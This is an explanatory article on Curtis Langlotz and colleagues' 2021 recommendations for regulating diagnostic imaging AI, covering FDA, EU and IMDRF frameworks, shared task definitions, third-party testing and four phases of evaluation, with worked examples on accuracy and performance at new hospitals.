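# Curtis Langlotz's recommendations on regulating diagnostic imaging AI

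## The rules the 2021 paper reviewed and the six gaps it found

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that finds, measures or classifies signs of disease on X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. "Regulatory Frameworks for Development and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnostic Imaging Algorithms" reviews how regulators treat this software. The *Journal of the American College of Radiology* published the paper online in October 2020 and in print in March 2021. David Larson, Daniel Rubin and Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University wrote it with Hugh Harvey of University College London, Neville Irani of the University of Kansas Medical Center and Justin Tse of the University of California, Los Angeles.

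Langlotz is a professor of radiology, medicine and biomedical data science at Stanford and an associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In 2021 he also directed Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging and chaired HAI's health policy committee.

The recommendations are joint work, and Larson, the first author, explained them to the public in Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020). The group recommends separating the diagnostic task from the algorithm that performs it, defining performance by more than accuracy, dividing evaluation into discrete steps, encouraging third-party assessment, and building all of this into the manufacturer's development process. The three Stanford authors, Larson, Rubin and Langlotz, restated the recommendations twice for policymakers. Their policy brief, *Improving AI Software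 for Healthcare Diagnostics* (2021), lists four actions because it combines the last two recommendations, while their Brookings article, *Building better diagnostic standards for medical AI*, lists all five.

### How imaging software reaches the market

Regulators call this kind of product "software as a medical device" (SaMD). The term comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that agrees on common terms and guidance. It covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, so it includes a program that marks possible tumours on a mammogram but not the code that runs a pacemaker. Petrick (2020), in a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave other examples from imaging, including software that plans radiation therapy and software that recommends treatment based on a scan.

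American law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026. Imaging AI still does not qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the first of the law's four criteria for exemption excludes anything that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image.

A manufacturer must therefore seek FDA authorization before selling an imaging algorithm, through one of three routes that depend on the product's risk. Under 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest risk class. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls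 and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). That route does not require prospective testing in people, so a company can win clearance with results on stored scans.

All three routes are premarket review, in which the regulator judges evidence before the first sale. Postmarket monitoring tracks how the device performs once hospitals are using it. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse such data under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, notes that the agency considers this authority limited and says it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Because an algorithm, unlike a hip implant, can change after it is sold, the balance between premarket review and postmarket monitoring was already the main regulatory question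 about AI when Larson and colleagues began their review.

### The international forum: risk categories and clinical evaluation

The IMDRF's guidance is the oldest of the three frameworks in the paper, and the other two are partly based on it. The forum defined its terms in 2013, published a risk framework in 2014, added principles for quality management in 2015 and finished its principles for clinical evaluation in 2017. The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers until a national regulator adopts it.

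The risk framework requires a manufacturer to state two things about its product: how much weight the software's output carries in a medical decision, and how serious the patient's condition is. The two answers together give a category from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), as the FDA laid out in a 2019 discussion paper, FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*:

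| Role of the software's output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |

The same software can fall in different categories depending on what the company claims about it. For example, a program that gives radiologists a confidence score for a serious disease drives clinical management, and falls in category II, if the company offers the score as an aid to diagnosis. It moves to category III if the company claims that the score is a definitive diagnosis.

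Under the clinical evaluation principles, the company should provide evidence that the software's output has an accepted link to the disease (valid clinical association), that the software processes its input correctly (analytical validation), and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients (clinical validation).

The forum later circulated a draft that builds on the 2014 risk framework, IMDRF's *Medical Device Software Considerations for Device and Risk Characterization* (2024), and adopted the final version in January 2025. The final version (IMDRF, 2025) offers a sample statement of intended use and explains how to identify, estimate and categorise the risks of software. The FDA adopted the clinical evaluation principles as its own guidance in 2017 but withdrew that guidance on January 7, 2026, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reported. McCarty's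 *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) suggests that the withdrawal may be part of a wider relaxation of the rules for digital health products.

### The European Union: clinical evaluation and postmarket planning

European law is binding, and it covers more of what happens after a device is sold. The Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to gather clinical data on its device, appraise the data in a clinical evaluation report, and write a plan for monitoring the device once it is in use. For all but the lowest risk class, a notified body (a certification organisation designated by a national government) checks the file before the product goes on sale, working mainly from the manufacturer's own documents.

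The Regulation began to apply on May 26, 2021, after the paper went online. A second law, the AI Act, has also been in force since August 2024. As adopted, the Act would apply its duties for high-risk AI to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by a year.

Two laws have not made the rules much more specific to imaging. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence (AI) system's behavioral performance for image-based diagnostics* surveyed European and international texts and found that those that apply to image-based diagnosis are mostly general rules for medical AI. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025) tried to supply some of the missing detail in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*. They proposed a score for AI devices whose domains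 include valid clinical association and technical performance. "Valid clinical association" is a term from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), so European researchers still use the forum's principles even though the FDA has dropped them.

### The FDA: precertification and algorithms that change

The paper reviewed two American proposals, neither of which was law. The older one, the Software Precertification programme, would have shifted much of the FDA's scrutiny from the product to the company. Under the working model of January 2019, a manufacturer would submit to an "excellence appraisal" of its culture of quality and record in developing and monitoring software. A company that passed would get a streamlined review of its products and in return would keep tracking how they performed in real use.

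The agency tested the idea in a pilot that began in 2017. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how the law repeatedly restricted the pilot. The FDA enrolled only nine participants because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts identical questions to ten or more. It could formally apply the approach only to De Novo requests, which left few devices to try it on. Any special controls that came out of such a request would also have bound later makers of equivalent devices, including companies that had never joined the pilot. The FDA also could not make participants provide anything that existing law did not already require. It closed the pilot in September 2022 and judged the model "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities",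 so reviving it would require an act of Congress.

The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper dealt with the narrower problem of adaptive algorithms, which keep learning from new cases. Almost every AI product the agency had allowed onto the market was "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. With an adaptive algorithm, the version in use a year after clearance may give different outputs from the version the FDA reviewed. Under the existing rules, most retraining would require another premarket review.

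The discussion paper sorted changes into three types. Some affect only performance, such as retraining the software to find more of the suspicious lesions on a mammogram. Others affect inputs, for instance by making the software work with CT scanners from more manufacturers. The rest affect the intended use, such as extending it from adults to children. A manufacturer would list the changes it expected to make ("SaMD pre-specifications") and explain how it would make and check each one (an "algorithm change protocol"). Together, the two documents form a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA would review along with the product. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) notes that much of the scheme came from precertification, including the requirement that a company first have an established quality system with good machine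 learning practices. The FDA also expected manufacturers to monitor real-world performance and to be open about it.

The FDA kept this proposal, and its January 2021 action plan promised draft guidance on change control plans, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices* reported. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. As of late 2026, the American framework still includes the part about updates but no longer includes the attempt to rethink the first review.

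### The six gaps

Larson and Langlotz thought the FDA's discussion paper was a good start, and the group as a whole called the existing frameworks a solid foundation but objected to what they left out. The group's experts identified the gaps by reading regulatory documents and did not measure how often any of the problems occurs, so the case for each gap depends on the reasoning behind it.

The frameworks do not separate defining a diagnostic task, such as deciding what counts as pneumonia on a chest X-ray, from writing a program that applies the definition. The closest thing to a task description in the FDA's discussion paper is the intended use, which describes a product and its manufacturer's claims about it. The clinical criteria therefore sit inside proprietary software, where doctors cannot inspect them and a company can change them with an update.

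Even where a task has its own definition, that definition tends to be vague. Radiologists have always applied most diagnostic categories informally, and two of them may read the same scan differently. Developers, who usually know less medicine, have to turn this informal practice into exact instructions. Brookings cites stroke imaging and blood flow measurement, where manufacturers designed the classification and measurement schemes without input from standard-setting bodies. A vague definition lets the company choose which answers count as correct, which makes its accuracy figure less informative.

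Buyers and regulators also have no way to compare two algorithms that claim to do the same thing. This problem can arise when products use different scales. In the early months of COVID-19, radiologists proposed several scales for the severity of lung damage, all starting at 0 but with a top score of 4, 6 or 25, so a score of 4 could mean the worst possible lungs or fairly mild disease. Larson considered this variety healthy in a young field, since doctors normally try out rival scales and settle on one. But he worried that companies would build different scales into their products before doctors had settled on one, "hardwiring the chaos". 510(k) clearance does not solve the problem, because the FDA checks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one and does not rank the products on a common set of images. Larson and colleagues add that without direct comparison, manufacturers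 have less reason to strive for the best possible performance.

The fourth gap is that the frameworks describe safety and performance too loosely. A program may be right on nearly all test scans and still be dangerous if it gives a confident answer on a blurred image. Larson wanted software to alert users when it cannot do its job, and said in 2020 that nobody had really required that level of reliability. He told Stanford HAI that building a program that is right most of the time is much easier than building one that is "almost never wrong".

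Performance also varies between hospitals because their patients, scanners and image quality differ. Testing at a few well-run sites is therefore weak evidence of performance elsewhere, but most hospitals lack the staff and data to run their own tests, and the frameworks provided no resources for this testing. Langlotz himself said in Stanford HAI's *How Can We Better Regulate Health AI?* (2024) that radiology algorithms "don't generalize well to new populations" and that many potential customers struggle to find out whether a product will work in their practice. He wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, much as drug trial reports open with a table of the patients who took part.

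*Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care* (2022), an international study, gives some outside support to these last three complaints. It took up the six gaps and presented them as faults of European device law in particular. Its interviews and focus group concentrated on comparison, performance and testing at each site. Participants wanted companies to report results and code openly, and they wanted ways other than randomised trials to prove that a product works. They also said that regulators' own staff lack skills and knowledge, an obstacle not included in the six gaps. These are opinions from people in the field, so they show that others recognised the problems but not how much harm the problems do.

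The last gap is the conflict of interest in letting a manufacturer develop a product, test it and then use the results to market it. The Brookings article makes the strongest claim on this point, that companies may carefully select the test data they present to regulators, or even manipulate or augment it. It names no company and cites no case, so it establishes that companies have an incentive and an opportunity to do this, but not that any have done it. The frameworks did little to remove either. European notified bodies work mainly from the manufacturer's file, and precertification would have relied even more on the company's own conduct, since a firm that was appraised well would have received a lighter review of each product.

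## Defining the diagnostic task separately and testing algorithms independently

### Who writes the definition

Larson and colleagues first recommend that a body without conflicts of interest, rather than the manufacturer, define each diagnostic task and maintain and update the definition. They think medical societies may suit this role best. The manufacturer would only apply the definition. Larson told Stanford HAI that companies should refine their algorithms but "shouldn't be changing the clinical scoring system". The Brookings article adds that developers would have to use the medical community's standard and update their software as the standard changes.

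Each definition would have four parts. For a score of lung damage from COVID-19 on CT scans, they might look like this:

- The background reviews what doctors know about the disease and states the medical aim of the score, such as deciding which patients need a hospital bed.
- The description gives the criteria, the measurements and every category a scan can fall into. It settles what counts as damaged lung, how to estimate the damaged share, and whether "cannot score this scan" is a permitted answer.
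- The labelling instructions tell the people who mark up images whether to outline each damaged area or give one score per lobe, and what to do when two of them disagree.
- The illustrations show typical scans for each score, along with counterexamples that look similar for another reason, such as fluid in the lungs from heart failure.

Labelling instructions matter more for software than for people. A radiologist can interpret a vague criterion using training and experience, but a program learns the criterion from labelled images, so the labellers' decisions in doubtful cases become its working definition.

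Larson and colleagues accept that a developer may sometimes have to propose a definition itself, in which case it should publish the definition. Doctors can then criticise it, and rival companies can build algorithms that meet it.

The recommendation assumes that a medical society is free of conflicts of interest, which is questionable. Radiologists are paid to read scans, and some members of a standards committee may also advise AI companies. The policy brief has no rule for choosing the committee and no deadline for its work. Still, others can correct a society's criteria if it publishes them, while a company can keep its criteria secret. Radiology also has a working precedent in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard terms and categories for breast imaging.

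### Why the COVID-19 scales defeat comparison

Without a shared definition of the diagnostic task, it is hard to compare products. The rival COVID-19 scales, for example, have top scores of 4, 6 and 25. A hypothetical Product A scores scans from 0 to 4 and matches its company's radiologists on 80% of them, while Product B scores from 0 to 25 and matches its own company's radiologists on 60%. Product A's higher rate doesn't show that it is better, because its task is easier. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with Product A's five possible scores and about 4% of the time with Product B's 26.

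Running both products on the same scans would not show how they compare, because the two companies have no common set of right answers. Converting the scores doesn't work either. A 2 out of 4 becomes 12.5 out of 25, which Product B cannot give, and the conversion assumes that proportional steps on the two scales represent the same amount of damage. The scales may not even measure the same thing, since Brookings describes them as ways to judge both the likelihood and the severity of the disease. If both companies had to use one definition, a tester could give both products the same scans and count the errors. Larson thought that if regulators cannot compare algorithms in a controlled setting, they "will have no idea" how the products compare in the real world.

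Software also makes a bad scale harder to abandon. Doctors can switch scales by changing how they write their reports, but a company has to relabel its images, retrain its algorithm and perhaps go back to the regulator. Its customers may also have years of patient records on the old scale. These difficulties support Larson's warning about hardwired chaos.

A strict rule that developers must wait until doctors agree on a scale would have kept hospitals from getting COVID-19 software in the months when they most wanted it. Letting developers publish a provisional definition would avoid the delay, but they would need to switch to the common standard once it exists.

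### What manufacturers publish about their tasks

Companies that sell products in the United States disclose very little of what a task definition would contain. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling instructions and reference standards in the public 510(k) summaries of radiology AI. Larson co-authored both this study and the proposal, so he was testing his own criticism, but anyone can check the counts against the FDA's database.

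The team found 298 radiology devices with 510(k) clearance as of October 2023. It excluded 200 that manage and process images and studied the other 98, which detect, diagnose or triage. Because the 510(k) summaries often lack detail, it also searched product web pages and the peer-reviewed papers those pages listed.

None of the 98 devices had labelling instructions in any of these places, and only one company gave access to its training data. For 56 devices, the team found no explanation of how the company had set the reference standard, the answers that count as correct in a test. The summaries for another 27 mentioned experts without describing their qualifications. Those for the remaining 15 named a firmer basis for the standard: a biopsy for seven, an established clinical standard such as BI-RADS for five, and a measurement from another medical device for three.

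The team found peer-reviewed papers for 13 devices, but these added little, since only three of the devices had papers with a clear, accepted definition of the right answer. One such paper, on software that finds blocked arteries in the brain, used surgical anatomy to specify the exact site of the blockage. It shows that a developer can define the right answer without revealing how its algorithm works.

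These figures measure public disclosure. The FDA does not have to publish everything a company submits, so its reviewers may have seen instructions that buyers cannot see. But a hospital that wants to know what a product means by "nodule" has only the public documents and what the salesperson will tell it. Researchers already expect more of one another. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that guidance documents in the field frequently cover the reference standard and labelling procedures.

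Youssef and colleagues also traced each device back through the older products to which its maker had claimed equivalence. All 25 devices that diagnose, whether or not they also detect, descend from two originals, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. For these diagnostic products, "substantially equivalent" does not mean that two devices perform the same task. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, was cleared as equivalent to the fracture detector. A later product for collapsed lungs claimed equivalence to another fracture detector, and one that looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed equivalence to one that looks for breast lesions. The team found no such mismatches among the 73 devices that only triage or only detect.

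### Testing by a third party

A company that runs its own test can pick scans on which its algorithm does well, even when it uses a society's definition of the task. The group therefore encourages assessment by outside evaluators, namely clinical research organisations (firms that run trials for drug companies), research laboratories, and other bodies that develop and maintain reference collections of images.

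The evaluator would start with a set of scans that represents different diseases, patient groups, and types and brands of scanner. Experts would label the scans according to the task definition. Each company would submit its algorithm, and the evaluator would run all the algorithms on the same scans and report the results. This testing happens in the second of the group's four phases, before effectiveness testing in a real clinic.

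Independent testing works only if the evaluator keeps the scans hidden. A developer who has seen them can train on them, and the score then measures memorization. Repeated use also makes hidden scans a less reliable test. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of an algorithm, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test of 500 scans and advertises only the best result. If the versions make their mistakes independently, luck alone would raise that result to about 92.5%. The evaluator can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every score.

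Third-party testing prevents a manufacturer from choosing the scans, deciding which answers are right or withholding a bad result. But an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests still has a financial reason to please them, and neither the brief nor the Brookings article settles who would pay. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the evaluator or charging all companies a standard fee.

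Other Stanford researchers have since made a similar recommendation for mental health chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which calls for a trusted third-party evaluator.

### Models that look for hundreds of findings

The 2021 proposal fits a product that does one thing, such as finding lung nodules, but is harder to apply to a model that detects nearly every abnormality a chest X-ray can show. In May 2024, Langlotz led a closed workshop at Stanford with 55 policymakers, scientists, doctors, developers and patient advocates. Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* (2024) summarises the discussion without saying who held which view. The FDA requires evidence for each diagnostic capability, and submitting it for a product with hundreds of capabilities "is not commercially feasible". As a result,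 global companies may bring reduced versions of their software to the American market.

Rare findings explain much of the expense. To collect 100 positive examples of a finding that appears on one in 1,000 X-rays, a company has to search about 100,000 X-rays and have experts confirm what they show. The company can use the same X-rays for many findings, but the rarest finding determines how many X-rays it needs.

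Third-party testing would ease this problem, because one organisation could collect the scans once and test every company's product on them. But a society would have to write hundreds of task definitions, each with its own labelling instructions and counterexamples, and keep them all up to date. It could reasonably begin with the findings that are most dangerous to miss, but the group does not set an order of priority in its published summaries.

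Workshop participants suggested public-private partnerships to manage the burden of evidence, possibly with more emphasis on surveillance after sale. They also wanted companies to share details of test data and performance during clearance, so hospitals could judge whether a product would work safely for them. Some called for finer risk categories. The FDA puts the vast majority of AI devices in its moderate-risk class, even though software that measures a blood vessel for a doctor to check is much less risky than software that decides which mammograms no doctor needs to read.

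Langlotz was more sceptical about general language models, which can attempt almost any medical question. In his July 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, he called their role in medicine overhyped. Papers had shown such models passing medical certifying exams and solving abstract clinical problems, but he did not "see a clear path to regulatory approval" for using them that way. One reason was that they hallucinate, or state false things fluently. The other was that a model trained on the internet learns how much people discuss a disease online, which is a poor guide to how common it is. He preferred to train models on high-quality medical data alone and then build specialised models from them. Specialised models would suit the 2021 proposal better because their tasks can be defined.

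The FDA has since cleared at least one product with a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, with a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol. UpDoc is more limited than the general medical adviser that Langlotz doubted regulators would approve.

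### The FDA's competency-based approach

On August 18, 2026, the FDA proposed another way to handle broad models in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure of its input data to create new content such as text or images. This definition would cover a model that drafts a radiology report from a scan, but not a conventional classifier that checks a scan for hundreds of findings, even though the classifier raises the same problem of evidence.

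The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices roughly as the medical profession assesses doctors. Nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every possible case. The idea already had support at the Stanford workshop, where 56% of poll respondents wanted regulators to govern health AI like medical professionals.

The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA would judge by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. These two criteria resemble those in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2014 risk framework. The law firm WSGR notes in its summary of the paper that a measurement can carry significant risk even if it comes with no recommendation, because users may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

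Before sale, the device would go through "benchmarking", which means standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions and had lobbied for parts of this approach, lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, measurements and calculations, communication |
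| Generalisability | Consistent answers across repeated runs and rewording, performance across patient groups |
| Agentic competence (only for systems that carry out tasks on their own) | Safe planning, noticing errors in tools, asking a human before irreversible actions |

"Clinical confirmation" would then test the device under real or realistic conditions. A company might run it on past patients' data, or in a hospital with its output hidden from the treating doctors. It might also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA does not expect every device to need one.

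The approach could spare companies from submitting separate evidence for every finding, but an overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that misses all ten torn aortas in a benchmark of 1,000 scans can still score 99%. Separate tests for emergencies would catch this failure only if the benchmark's designers included torn aortas in them.

It would not remove the need for task definitions either. Examiners would still need a definition of pneumonia to decide whether a draft report that mentions "possible early pneumonia" is right. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the related criticism that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary, even though companies should derive their pass marks from those requirements. Lenz says this question should arguably come before risk and assessment methods. Larson and colleagues had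 already put the task definition first.

The FDA's ideas on testing come closer to the 2021 recommendations. The agency asks whether qualified third parties could maintain hidden datasets, run or assess parts of the testing, or develop standards that it could recognise. It also acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data. It would expect whoever judges a device's answers, whether experts or a language model, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. But the agency also envisages tests that a company develops for its own device. Independent judges would not remove the conflict of interest if the company could still choose easy questions.

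The FDA also suggests that developers of general models could voluntarily file information about their training data and known failures, and device makers could then cite these files in their applications. The files would be confidential, so they would help FDA reviewers but would not give hospitals the details that Youssef and colleagues found missing.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels would match its existing device classes. The agency also asks whether stronger monitoring after a device goes on sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed for this, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. The discussion paper sets no policy, and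 the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers.

By 2025, the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways for generative AI, while AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the existing ones sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Langlotz and 15 co-authors filed a response dated October 19, 2026, the last day for comments. Stanford HAI lists it among the publications on its *Healthcare AI Policy* page.

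## Measuring more than accuracy, in four phases of testing

A tester who reports only an algorithm's accuracy on stored scans can mislead buyers, even if the tester is independent and uses a shared task definition. Larson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring other qualities as well, and evaluating algorithms in steps, with later steps carried out in working hospitals.

### Performance measures besides accuracy

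The paper lists 12 measures of performance, according to Stanford HAI. The Brookings article names six besides accuracy. It doesn't define them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings in engineering. For a program that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head, they would mean roughly this:

- Reliability: the program performs as well on the thousandth scan as on the first, and on every type of scanner it supports.
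- Applicability: it suits the patients at hand. A program that learned from adults' scans may not suit infants.
- Self-awareness of limitations: it detects when a scan is outside the range it can judge.
- Fail-safes: when it detects such a scan, it withholds its result and alerts the radiologist.
- Transparency: users can see what data the developer trained it on and how certain each result is.
- Auditability: it records the scan, the software version and the output, so an investigator can later work out why it missed a bleed.

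A tester can put a number on reliability but has to inspect the product to judge its audit trail, so a single overall score would hide too much. Larson compared the framework to the safety rules for cars and aircraft, and said that products that stop working "need to fail in a way that's not going to hurt people". Hugh Harvey, one of the paper's co-authors, spoke at a 2026 European Congress of Radiology session where speakers argued that accuracy alone is not enough to judge radiology AI (Perkins, 2026, in *Ethical AI in Radiology*).

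### How a fail-safe handles a poor scan

Suppose a confused patient moves during a head CT and the images blur. A program without a fail-safe processes them as usual and reports no bleeding. The radiologist then sees the same result as for a sharp scan of a healthy brain.

A program with a fail-safe first checks the images for blur, missing slices and unsupported formats, using limits the developer set during testing. This scan falls outside those limits, so the program marks it as rejected, gives the reason and produces no finding. The technologist can repeat the scan while the patient is still there, and the radiologist knows that the software has not checked the first one. Manufacturers should provide such rejection reasons under the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guide for radiology practices that the College developed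 with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM).

Rejections also change what an accuracy figure means. If a program is right on 95% of sharp scans and 60% of blurred ones, its overall accuracy on 900 sharp scans and 100 blurred ones is 91.5%. If it rejects every blurred scan, its accuracy on the rest is 95%, but radiologists get no help with the other 100. A company could raise the figure further by having the program reject anything difficult, so a tester should publish the rejection rate next to the accuracy.

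The software has to estimate its own uncertainty, because checking image quality will not catch a sharp scan of a condition that was missing from the training data. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), also based on interviews, recommends an alert whenever a prediction is likely to be unreliable. Interviews can show that doctors want this feature, but they can't establish how many products lack it.

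### The four phases

The group would have every algorithm pass through four phases, which Larson and colleagues set out in their policy brief:

| Phase | Question | Data | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Feasibility | Does the idea work under ideal conditions? | A small test set | The developer | Initial results, published where appropriate |
| II. Capability | How well does it work in a controlled test that imitates real conditions? | A reference set with varied diseases, patients and scanners | A third-party evaluator | The evaluator's report |
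| III. Effectiveness | Does it work as well in real clinics, and at each particular site? | Scans from working hospitals | The manufacturer and the hospitals | A clinical evaluation report and a predetermined change control plan, both submitted for review |
| IV. Durability | Does performance hold or improve over time? | New scans from routine use | The manufacturer and the hospitals | Monitoring data, which the manufacturer uses to refine the algorithm |

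The brief names a tester only for Phase II. The developer is the obvious tester in Phase I. Larson told Stanford HAI that the manufacturer should make sure performance at each site closely matches performance in testing and at early sites. A manufacturer needs the hospital's scans and staff to do that.

The group's five evaluation steps describe much of the same testing from the viewpoint of a user or evaluator. Defining the diagnostic task comes before Phase I. Testing capability matches Phase II. Phase III includes both testing effectiveness in real use and local validation at each hospital that installs the product. Monitoring durability matches Phase IV. No step matches Phase I, which tests feasibility, presumably because buyers have little use for a prototype's first results.

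The timing of Phase III is a problem because the brief puts submitting documents in the same phase as local validation, but hospitals cannot normally use a product routinely until the FDA has authorized it. A manufacturer would probably have to collect data for its report at a few research sites, then validate the product at other sites after authorization.

Larson compared the phases to drug trials. Both start small, leave the most realistic tests for products that have passed easier ones, and continue after the product goes on sale. But even the first phase of a drug trial gives the drug to people, while a developer can run Phases I and II on stored scans at no risk to patients. Drug trials also have no real equivalent of local validation, because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while an algorithm's output depends on the local scanners and how staff use them.

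The four phases resemble drug trials least in what they measure. A late-stage drug trial usually compares patients who receive the drug with patients who do not, to see whether it helps. The four phases measure how well an algorithm performs its task, and the brief does not require a comparison of patients' health with and without the algorithm. An algorithm could find every bleed without improving any patient's health if radiologists would have found the same bleeds just as quickly.

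Other proposals pay more attention to this. Park, Jackson and colleagues proposed a phased framework in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020) because the effects of medical AI depend on who uses it and where. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) adds two stages between validation and surveillance: tests of how clinicians work with the software, and studies that compare its clinical impact. Langlotz shares the concern about clinicians, and told Stanford HAI in 2024 that poorly designed interaction between people and AI can lead to bad outcomes.

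### A worked example of performance at a new hospital

The following numbers are invented. A program that looks for bleeding in the brain has a sensitivity of 95% in its Phase II test, meaning it flags 95% of the scans that show bleeding. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90% of the other scans unflagged. The test uses 1,000 scans, and 100 of them show bleeding.

A hospital then installs the program. Only 2% of its scans show bleeding, and sensitivity there is 85%. The middle column shows what would have happened if bleeding were rarer but the program had performed as well as in the test:

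| Per 1,000 scans | Test set | Hospital, if sensitivity had stayed at 95% | Hospital, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| True alarms | 95 | 19 | 17 |
| Missed bleeds | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 51% | 16% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |

Radiologists at the hospital would notice that about six of every seven alarms are false. The share of false alarms rises almost entirely because bleeds are rarer there, though the radiologists might conclude that the program works much worse than advertised. There are fewer true alarms because fewer patients have bleeds, and slightly more false ones because more patients are healthy. Any program with the same sensitivity and specificity would show the same pattern.

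The real drop in performance is in detecting bleeds. The program misses three of the 20, whereas at a sensitivity of 95% it would have missed one. Overall accuracy barely changes because most scans show no bleeding and a missed bleed counts the same as a false alarm, which is a good reason to report misses separately. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology included the rate of critical misses, such as bleeding inside the skull, among the key measures for AI in clinical use.

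The drop may have occurred because the hospital uses thicker image slices or a scanner whose images the program has rarely processed, or because its patients arrive earlier, with smaller bleeds. It could also be chance, since a program whose true sensitivity is still 95% would miss three or more of 20 bleeds about one time in 13. The hospital needs more cases before it can conclude that the software is at fault.

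### How much testing cleared devices have had

Researchers studying radiology AI often skip external validation, which means testing an algorithm on data from outside the institutions that supplied its development data. When they do test externally, performance commonly falls, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. Narrow training data makes such drops more likely, and Stanford HAI has reported that most AI diagnostic tools are trained on patient data from just three US states.

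The FDA's public records contain little that would let a hospital predict such a drop. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices. About half reported a clinical performance study, and the documents for a quarter stated that there had been none. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave separate data for men and women, and only a quarter covered age groups. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) reports that, for the same devices, only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 2% were randomised. It also reports that devices without clinical validation are 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The missing studies may not have caused the recalls, since companies that skip them may differ in other ways.

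Evidence that patients benefit is much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports a search of trial registries and journals for studies of devices cleared through December 5, 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for 34 of them. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Both surveys cover all kinds of medical AI, so the figures for imaging alone may differ.

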